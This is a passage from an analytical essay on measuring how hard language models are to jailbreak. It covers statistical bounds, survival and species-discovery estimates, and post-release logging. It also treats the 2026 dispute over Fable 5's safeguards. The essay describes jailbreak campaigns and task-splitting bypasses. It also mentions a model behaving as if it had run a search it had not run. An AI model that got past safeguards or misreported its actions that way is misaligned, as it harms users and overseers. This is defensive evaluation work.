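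Both the rule of three and the even-chance result assume that the rate stays constant and that each hour of attack is an independent trial. They also assume that the attackers in the test resemble those who come later, and that the organiser learns of every break. Jailbreaking violates all of these assumptions to some degree.

### The crowd may not include the right person

Some people can break a system and others can't, however long they try. If 1% of potential attackers could break a system, a crowd of 183, the number active in Anthropic's first bounty, would have a 16% chance of including none of them (0.99^183 ≈ 0.16). In that case, the crowd still wouldn't break the system with ten times as many hours. The organiser would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one capable attacker.

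One per cent is a realistic share of people who could break such a system, since four of the 339 participants Anthropic counted in the public demo got through all eight questions. If we apply the rule of three to people instead of hours, up to 1.6% of people like those in the first bounty might have been able to break that system. If 100,000 similar people tried, as many as 1,600 might succeed.

The number of participants also overstates how thoroughly the system was tested when a break takes a long time to develop. People in the first bounty averaged about 16 hours each, while the universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's second-generation tests took 27 hours or more on average. If a break needs 30 hours of one person's work, a hundred people who leave after ten hours add 1,000 hours to the total but have no chance of finding it. If only 20 of the 183 participants stayed for 30 hours, the upper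 bound on the share of people working that long who could break the system is about 14%.

The bounty produced no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, which gives an upper bound of about one per 190,000. This bound applies only to attackers like those in the bounty, so it is consistent with outside experts having found universal jailbreaks. Recruiting more participants of the same kind would not extend the bound to other attackers.

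Littlewood and Strigini warn of the same problem with software, since a program's reliability can vary greatly from one site to another. They knew of no measure of the stress an environment puts on a program that would let engineers convert reliability measured at one site into reliability at another. Nobody has a reliable way to convert an hour of bounty effort into an hour of expert effort either.

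### Copied attempts and attackers who learn

Attackers reuse what others have tried and make many small changes to their own prompts. Suppose 100,000 attempts consist of 2,000 ideas, each tried in 50 versions that always succeed or fail together. The organiser has then tested only 2,000 ideas. The upper bound on the share of ideas that work is one in 667, whereas a calculation based on attempts would give one in 33,000.

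Versions of an idea usually differ a little in their results. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with a formula for the effective number of trials:

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of versions per idea and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of those versions. With 50 versions per idea and a correlation of 0.5, 100,000 attempts provide about as much information as 3,900 independent ones.

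An organiser could estimate m by grouping similar prompts. Dziemian and colleagues did this with successful attacks from Gray Swan's injection contest. They represented the meaning of each attack as a list of 768 numbers and linked attacks with very similar lists. The largest group contained 63 attacks that differed only slightly. Grouping a bounty's failed attempts the same way would show how many different ideas the safeguards withstood.

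Another problem is that the break rate can rise during a campaign as participants learn. In the injection contest, for example, some models began to break faster once participants had found a reusable template.

Anthropic's demo shows that this can badly mislead an organiser who stops early. Nobody had answered all eight questions by the end of the fifth day. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,600 by then. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of one finisher per 880 hours, or about 1.2 over the last two days, but four entrants finished in that time. Even at the upper bound, the chance of four or more finishing was only about 3%.

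Participants were presumably learning throughout the week, but the late prizes and the fixed order of the levels also made a finish more likely towards the end. An upper bound should be reported with a date, because it depends on the tools and published techniques attackers had at the time.

### Breaks that nobody reports

A clean record means only that the organiser didn't learn of a break. If a share r of breaks gets reported, the rate of reported breaks is r × λ. The rule of three limits that product, so the bound on the true rate is:

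λ ≤ 3 ÷ (r × n)

If participants report every break, 1,700 hours without a reported break puts the upper bound on the break rate at one per 567 hours. If they report half of their breaks, the bound rises to one per 283 hours, and if they report a tenth, to one per 57. A participant might not report a jailbreak because they want to use or sell it later, or because it falls short of the prize threshold. Some people have also withheld breaks after a model's release.

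Grading errors also lower r. If participants submit 80% of their breaks and the graders recognise 76% of those, r is about 0.61 and the bound is one break per 345 hours. Grading the complete logs makes up for unsubmitted breaks, but not for those the graders miss. After release, attackers may use other services or run a model on their own machines, where the developer has no logs.

OpenAI had to allow for imperfect detection when it tried to predict how often its models would misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies to users for new kinds of misbehaviour. If they found none, the rule of three would suggest that no new kind occurs in more than one in 233,000 replies.

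They assumed, more cautiously, that their reviewers would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted a 95% chance of noticing all of them. To meet that target, each kind has to appear about 20 times on average, instead of three. The smallest rate they could rule out was therefore 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. Jailbreak campaigns rarely publish a detection threshold like this, but an organiser who searches logs for unreported breaks could calculate one in the same way.

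### Survival curves for people who stop early

Participants in a bounty stop at different times, and most stop before they succeed. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early. They treat these patients as censored, meaning that their outcomes are unknown after they leave, and use their data up to that point.

The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier curve. In an invented bounty with ten participants, two give up after 5 and 8 hours, and a third breaks the system after 12. Two more leave after 20 and 25 hours, and a sixth breaks it after 30. A seventh leaves after 40 hours, and the last three are still trying when the bounty ends at 60.

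Eight people were still working at 12 hours, when one of them broke the system. Five were still working at 30 hours, when another did. The estimated chance that the system withstands a participant through 30 hours is therefore 7/8 × 4/5, or 70%. This means an estimated 30% of people who keep going that long would break it, compared with the 20% we get by dividing the two successes by all ten participants.

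The method assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay. The curve makes the system look weaker against the whole crowd than it is if people leave because they are out of ideas, and stronger if they leave because they have found a jailbreak and want to keep it to themselves. When nobody succeeds, the curve stays flat at 100%, and the useful information is how many people were still trying after 10, 30 and 100 hours.

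*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to automated attacks on AI agents. The study used 176 harmful prompts and measured time by the number of attack strategies tried. Each strategy was a plan that an attacking model pursued for up to ten turns. The attacker tried up to ten strategies per prompt, stopping at its first success. If all ten failed, the study treated the prompt as censored after the tenth.

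They then added up the share of prompts broken within one strategy, within two, and so on up to ten, and called the total the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose attackers break each of two agents on 60% of prompts within ten strategies. The total is 6.0 for an agent if every success comes with the first strategy and 0.6 if every success comes with the tenth, even though the final success rate is the same.

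Survival analysis can also test the rule of three's assumption of a constant hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works given that all the earlier ones failed. If the hazard rises, attackers are probably learning, and if it falls, the remaining targets are probably harder. Talokar and colleagues compared hazards between languages using a model that allowed each harmful task its own difficulty. A bounty organiser could use the same model to compare experienced participants with beginners.

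### Near misses and repeated finds

A campaign without a full break usually produces some partial ones, and how often people find the same ones helps in estimating whether the next will be new. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to make this estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a naturalist has caught n animals and f₁ species have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species is about f₁ ÷ n.

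Marcel Böhme applied this method to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He studied fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on very many generated inputs and checks for crashes. In his analogy, each input corresponds to a caught animal and each new program behaviour corresponds to a species.

The chance that a jailbreak campaign's next partial break will use a new strategy can be estimated by treating partial breaks as animals and strategies as species. Suppose two bounties each produce 40 partial breaks from 12 strategies, and no full break. In the first, seven strategies appeared only once, so the chance is about 7/40, or 18%. In the second, only one strategy appeared once, so the chance is about 1/40, or 3%. Participants in the second bounty have probably found most of the strategies that a crowd like theirs can find.

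A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the minimum number of undiscovered species as f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂), where f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. With seven strategies found once and three found twice, at least eight more probably remain undiscovered.

Of the five groups of widely effective attacks that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the injection contest, four came from one person each and the fifth from nine people. If those nine worked separately, there were 13 finds, and the next person to produce a widely effective attack would have had roughly a 31% chance (4/13) of producing one from a new group. Thirteen finds are very few for such an estimate, but the result suggests that the contest ended well before participants had run out of new groups of attacks.

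These estimates are probably too optimistic when attackers learn as they go, as red-teamers do. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in 2021 that standard estimators substantially understated the remaining risk for fuzzers that adjust their inputs during a run, because the chance of finding a given error rises over time.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use near misses differently. Their method splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It samples prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps those with the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If a tenth of the responses pass each of three stages and 40% of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or one in 2,500. This takes far fewer prompts than sampling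 until a one-in-2,500 event has occurred several times.

Eshra and colleagues tested the method on very long and repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. For jailbreaks, the number of forbidden questions answered could mark the stages. However, a strategy that gets five questions answered may not lead to one that gets all eight answered, and the probability applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how often something will happen in deployment, and attackers' prompts are especially unlikely to match a distribution chosen in advance.

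### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the rule of three, a tester needs 30,000 answers without a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, can estimate rates that low from about 500 answers to a single request. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

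estimated rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version]

If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a break. The method matched brute-force sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

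Even low rates of harmful answers matter when someone can ask repeatedly. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant, gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the requests when it returned only its most likely answer. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the probability for another.

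In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic try to forecast from a small test how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. They estimate this probability, p, for each test prompt, even those that never produced a harmful output during the test, and then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities. In their data, −ln(p) for the worst prompt tended to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grew tenfold.

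Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. If p is the worst prompt's chance of working, −ln(p) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in prompts has the same effect, −ln(p) will be about 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 would then work about once in 60 tries, more than 160 times as often as the worst of 1,000.

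Jones and colleagues tested this with machine-written requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That accuracy helps in judging whether a risk is remote or imminent, but it is too imprecise to certify a system. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence or keyword, which is a crude proxy for useful instructions. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may.

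Williams and colleagues avoid artificial prompts by taking real ChatGPT conversations and having an unreleased model write the next reply. The rates of misbehaviour they predicted were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That prediction was too low by a factor of 21, and they traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service.

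This approach suits misbehaviour that ordinary users encounter. Williams and colleagues point out that it is much weaker for rare catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The approach is weaker still for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, because no earlier conversation contains them.

### What failed attacks can support

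Defenders of jailbreak campaigns argue that motivated people's sustained failure to break a system is evidence that it is robust. The rule of three supports them. If nobody breaks a system in 1,700 hours, the average effort per break is probably at least 567 hours for people like the participants, or more than $28,000 at $50 an hour. The developer also has more time to detect an attacker who needs that long through monitoring. The result all but rules out a weak defence, since a system that broke once every ten hours on average would have essentially no chance of lasting 1,700.

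No number of failed attacks can prove that a system is unbreakable, because a later attack may still work. Sceptics argue on these grounds that nobody can infer security from failed attacks, and past results support them. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and participants broke all 22 models in Gray Swan's agent challenge. For 22 breaks out of 22, the formula (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) gives a 96% chance that a similar model would also break. Even so, a system that takes 600 hours to break is more secure than one that takes ten minutes.

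| Claim | Support from 1,700 hours without a break |
|---|---|
| Casual attackers will rarely succeed within a few hours | Strong |
| People like the participants need hundreds of hours per break on average | Good, if attempts were varied and people reported what they found |
| The system will survive 100,000 hours of public attack | Very weak |
| Experts with better tools will also fail | None, unless such experts took part |
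| No universal jailbreak exists | Almost none |

Software engineers have had a similar argument. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe respected practitioners who reject failure probabilities for design faults because they see them as a temptation to self-delusion. Others had cited the 1993 paper to defend certifying aircraft software without a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They want engineers to say how confident they are in any claim they make. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

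They also observe that cheap computing has made very long tests practical, so doubts about the test itself, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct, now matter more. Automated attackers have the same effect on jailbreak testing. They can raise n into the millions, but a larger n won't help if the grader misses a certain kind of break or every attack is a variation on the same few ideas.

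One practical response is to avoid needing an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. When planning a release, a developer could likewise assume that someone will find a universal jailbreak within a few hundred hours of skilled work, and then check whether monitoring, account bans and rapid repair would limit the harm.

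## Following a model after release

Developers can test monitoring, account bans and rapid repair only on a live service. But a live service is harder to learn from than a campaign, because nobody counts the attackers' hours, people who find a jailbreak may never report it, and the developer keeps changing the system. Months without a reported jailbreak are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards held, unless the developer keeps a good log.

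### What the log should contain

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and of each classifier, with dates | A break applies to one configuration |
| Changes to the rules on what the model may do | The same answer can be a break in June and allowed in September |
| Every report received, including rejected ones | Otherwise a rejected report looks the same as silence |
| How each report was judged, by whom and why | Developers have a reason to play down breaks |
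| Which model wrote the disputed answer | A weaker model may have taken over |
| Dates of the report, the fix and the retest | These give the time to fix |
| Searches of real traffic, and how far back they went | These can reveal breaks that nobody reported |

The time to fix a jailbreak depends on the date from which it is measured. Suppose an attacker starts using a jailbreak on March 1, a researcher reports it on March 20, the developer confirms it on March 22, and a fix goes live on March 25. The developer can truthfully report a three-day fix, counting from confirmation, although the jailbreak worked for 24 days. To find the date of first use, the developer has to search old traffic for the technique.

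That search can only go back as far as the saved traffic. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. In almost all cases, it then deletes the data. If the researcher in the example had waited until April 20, a search that day would have missed the first 20 days of misuse. Keeping traffic longer would let searches find older misuse, but it would reduce users' privacy.

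Fixes also need retesting on the day they go live and after every later update. A new classifier can let an old attack work again without anyone noticing, so the log should list every attack that has worked and record whether the fix still blocks it.

### A patched service and a frozen system

Suppose a service faces 3,000 hours of attacks in its first year. Attackers find five universal jailbreaks, and the developer fixes the safeguards after each one. They have spent 300 hours attacking the current version, the sixth, without finding another.

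The service as a whole broke once per 600 hours on average, with a 95% interval from about one per 260 to one per 1,850. The current version has no recorded breaks, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 100 hours. The developer could advertise either record, but a customer who will use the service for another year should look at how often new breaks appear and how long each one stays open.

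Someone who plans to run one version without updates needs the figure for that version, and each patch restarts the count. Some of the earlier evidence may still apply after a patch. If the developer adds a classifier and changes nothing else, requests that the old safeguards blocked will still be blocked, but an attack that used to fail may work if the developer retrains the existing classifier. Replaying the old attempts would catch some of these cases, though it wouldn't show what people could do after studying the new version.

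### Three claims about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Within three days, the company faced three separate claims about Fable 5's safeguards, which press coverage sometimes conflated.

One jailbreak claim came from a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce really dangerous material.

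Anthropic mainly argued that Pliny had only gotten past the model's own refusals. The classifiers run separately, so they keep working even when the model complies. This argument is strong for cybersecurity and chemistry, which the classifiers cover. It is weaker for psychological manipulation, which was not among the areas Anthropic listed for Fable 5's new classifiers. On such topics, the safeguards depend more on the model's refusals, and getting past them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answers are harmless.

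The UK AI Security Institute made a more serious claim, that its testers had developed a partial cyber jailbreak in a few days. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, announced it on launch day, so the testing must have started earlier. Anthropic's launch post also mentioned the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak, so the company knew when it released the model that a few days of expert work had partly succeeded.

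The claim that led to the model's withdrawal came from Amazon. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) at first linked the government's action to the UK institute's work, but noted that the Wall Street Journal had traced it to Amazon. The Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Anthropic later also said that the Amazon report was the cause.

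### The order of June 12

On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The government cited national security as its reason for the export controls, but officials also complained about the company's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the episode had damaged trust. The release was meant to be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Administration officials told the outlet that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

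The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that he declined. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take the model down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can refuse to withdraw a model without refusing to repair it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

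### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into Fable 5's safety margin.

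This is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what others could have obtained with the technique. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post reports no such test. The officials' claim that the full cyber abilities had been unlocked is even harder to assess, because they gave no example. Amazon declined to share details of its talks with governments.

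Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, went further than Anthropic and denied that there was a bypass. As quoted by Willison (2026) in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she said the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and the requests that worked were for ordinary defensive tasks. If she is right, no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs.

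The eventual fix flagged more harmless coding requests, which partly supports Moussouris. But the exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's own list of things Fable 5 should not do included developing exploits, even though they are useful for checking a patch. Most plausibly, the technique did get past a rule, but in a case where breaking it gave an attacker very little.

On June 30, Anthropic said that all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. That claim is less convincing for the UK institute's work, which described malicious answers and sometimes several malicious actions in a row. These sound closer to what Anthropic calls a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks some specific harmful behaviour. A log with a separate judgement for each report would have made the disagreement visible.

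### What the repair showed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, on June 30. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

Those 18 days are a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic can repair a live service. With the model offline, nobody could use the technique, so taking time over the fix was less dangerous. The company also had to satisfy the government. Willison quotes a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix". The model's return therefore suggests that officials were satisfied, but not necessarily that the safeguards were strong.

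Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who keeps trying could still get through, but that may not matter here, because Anthropic says the resulting answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A more important limitation is that the figure covers only that technique, so a log entry for the fix should also give the block rate for variations that people wrote after seeing the new classifier.

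Researchers from CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards it had ordered off the market, though strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the June dispute came from having no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

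A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
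| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The reviewer assesses capability gain first because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. For any other jailbreak, the reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level.

Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another. The ban on lowering it stops a developer from arguing a bad score down afterwards, but it doesn't stop anyone from scoring capability gain too low in the first place.

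Amazon's bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain on Anthropic's account, and close to the maximum on the officials' account. Using the scale would not have settled the argument in June, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one measurable thing, the capability gain.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show why the comparison matters. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

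A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore fall without any improvement in the safeguard. This makes sense when the rating is used to decide how urgently to respond, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that duplicates a free tool. But the rating is a bad measure of whether safeguards are getting stronger. Suppose a jailbreak's rating drops from high to zero because a rival's new model can do the same work, and the developer leaves the jailbreak unfixed. If the developer later puts a much more capable model behind the same classifier, the old jailbreak becomes dangerous again.

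A developer's scores also depend on its competitors' safeguards. FAR.AI subtitled its leaderboard announcement *Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model*, after it broke two of the four leading models it tested, spending less than $300 on each. If one of those two can help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-defended model adds little to what an attacker can already do. The better-defended model would then score better partly because another company's safeguards were weak.

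Discoverability can instead raise the score, because a secret technique scores zero on that axis and gets the maximum once someone posts it online. The log should keep the four separate scores, the date, and the tools used for comparison, so that anyone can later work out why a rating changed.

### Why people keep jailbreaks to themselves

A person who finds a serious jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it or quietly keep it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the available channels push too many people away from reporting. In August 2026, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks:

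| Route | Who can report | Payment | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for biological, chemical and similar weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Not without the company's permission |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Jailbreaks excluded from their disclosure programmes | – | – |

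Anthropic's agreement for the weapons bounty covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has signed it may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. They suspect that Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because of the pressure the company faced over Fable 5. The programme began when that model returned, which is consistent with their suspicion.

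A serious break can go unrecorded. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anyone counting public reports at the time would have found none, even though xAI had been told of the break.

Companies may have a legal reason to leave such reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove that a developer was negligent. The same concern would discourage a company from keeping the kind of log described here, which is a reason to require the log by law or have someone else keep it.

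Other organisations already keep partial records. 0DIN, a reward programme that Mozilla founded in 2024, publishes entries that list a jailbreak's severity and the models it affects. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the repair of ordinary software flaws since 1988. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers several companies' services and has a permanent reference number, a release date and a revision date. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body to publish how often each model breaks, how badly, and how long the repairs take.

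### Judging a jailbreak that nobody can see

People who find a universal jailbreak often have good reason to announce it without publishing the method, which others could use to misuse the model before it is fixed. Outsiders can then only believe the claim or ignore it. For instance, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote on August 3 that a recent universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A few days earlier, FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, had reported finding no universal jailbreak for the same model, though it had tried only fixed attacks. Without a version and a date, a reader can't tell whether such a jailbreak is new or one that OpenAI fixed before launch.

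A trusted third party could check a claim like this without publishing the method. The third party would write new forbidden questions, the finder would run them through the current version of the model, and the third party would confirm the version and grade the answers. The finder could also publish a hash of the prompt immediately. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long prompt, but if the finder later releases the prompt, anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash was published. The test would still be needed to show that the prompt worked.

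A jailbreak claim whose details are withheld belongs in the log as unconfirmed until someone checks it. Leaving it out would make the system look safer than the evidence supports, but counting it as a full break would let anyone damage a company's record with a social media post.

### Looking for breaks in real traffic

Developers can also search for jailbreaks that nobody has reported, as Anthropic did after Pliny's claim. Finding none is weak evidence that none exist if the search tends to miss jailbreaks. Developers can measure this by having staff use known jailbreaks from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and recording how many the team catches.

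Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same idea works for jailbreaks. Suppose outside researchers report 20 distinct jailbreaks in a year, and the developer's own monitoring finds 15, of which five were also reported. The estimated total is:

20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The two sources together found 30 different jailbreaks, so about 30 more probably remain unknown. Only five of the 15 jailbreaks that monitoring found had been reported, so the estimated probability that a jailbreak is reported is one third. This estimate is needed to correct the rule of three for unreported jailbreaks.

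The estimate assumes that being reported and being detected are unrelated, but they probably aren't. Crude, popular jailbreaks are likely to be both reported and detected, while a careful criminal avoids both, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Even so, outsiders would learn much more if the company published the three numbers than if it said only that it had found no evidence of misuse.

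### The record up to December 2026

The Fable models changed repeatedly during their first six months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 released |
| June 11 | Anthropic updates the behaviour of one safeguard, according to the system card's changelog |
| June 12 | Fable 5 withdrawn |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier |
| August | Biology safeguards narrowed |
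| September 1 | Fable 5.1 released, with looser rules on finding vulnerabilities |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 released, with far fewer blocked requests |

By December 5, 179 days had passed since the launch. For 19 of those days, the public could not use any Fable model and so could not attack one. No version was the newest for more than 69 days, and Fable 5.2 had been out for only 26 days. "Six months without a universal jailbreak" would therefore describe a series of different systems, even if it were true of each.

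The September rule change also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code and, in some cases, write inputs that demonstrate them. Much of what Amazon reported in June would probably be allowed today. A fall in reported jailbreaks after September could come from the new rules alone.

Those rules shaped how Anthropic judged the 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported during its tests of Fable 5.1. In one, the model found and patched a vulnerability, which is now permitted. In the other ten, the testers divided a forbidden task into smaller requests that were each allowed. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. Anthropic could reasonably say that no single answer broke its rules, but an attacker cares about the finished exploit. The log should count such cases separately, because a repair to the classifier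 may not stop them.

Anthropic did better when it changed its automated attack test. After the Fable 5 launch, it removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, and upgraded one of the graders. It then reran the revised test on Fable 5 and three other models rather than comparing new results with old ones, so changes to the test could not explain a difference between models. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

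Anthropic's September statement that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak also covered Fable 5 and Opus 5. The statement excludes less severe jailbreaks, such as those that produced harmful answers from Fable 5.1 in the automated study.

On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported the newest complaint, from a researcher who had worked with Carnegie Mellon's CERT team and found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic had marked both as resolved. The researcher tried one of them again shortly before the company's stock market listing and says that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic didn't answer further reports.

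This is one person's secondhand account and is unconfirmed for now. The jailbreak is called Inception, the same name as one in CERT/CC's public note from April 2025. If they are the same, the technique had been public for more than 19 months. "Resolved" could mean that Anthropic fixed the versions available at the time but a later model was vulnerable again, that the fix never worked properly, or that the company decided the answers were harmless. A log of the version tested, the reason for closing the report and the result of each later retest would show which.
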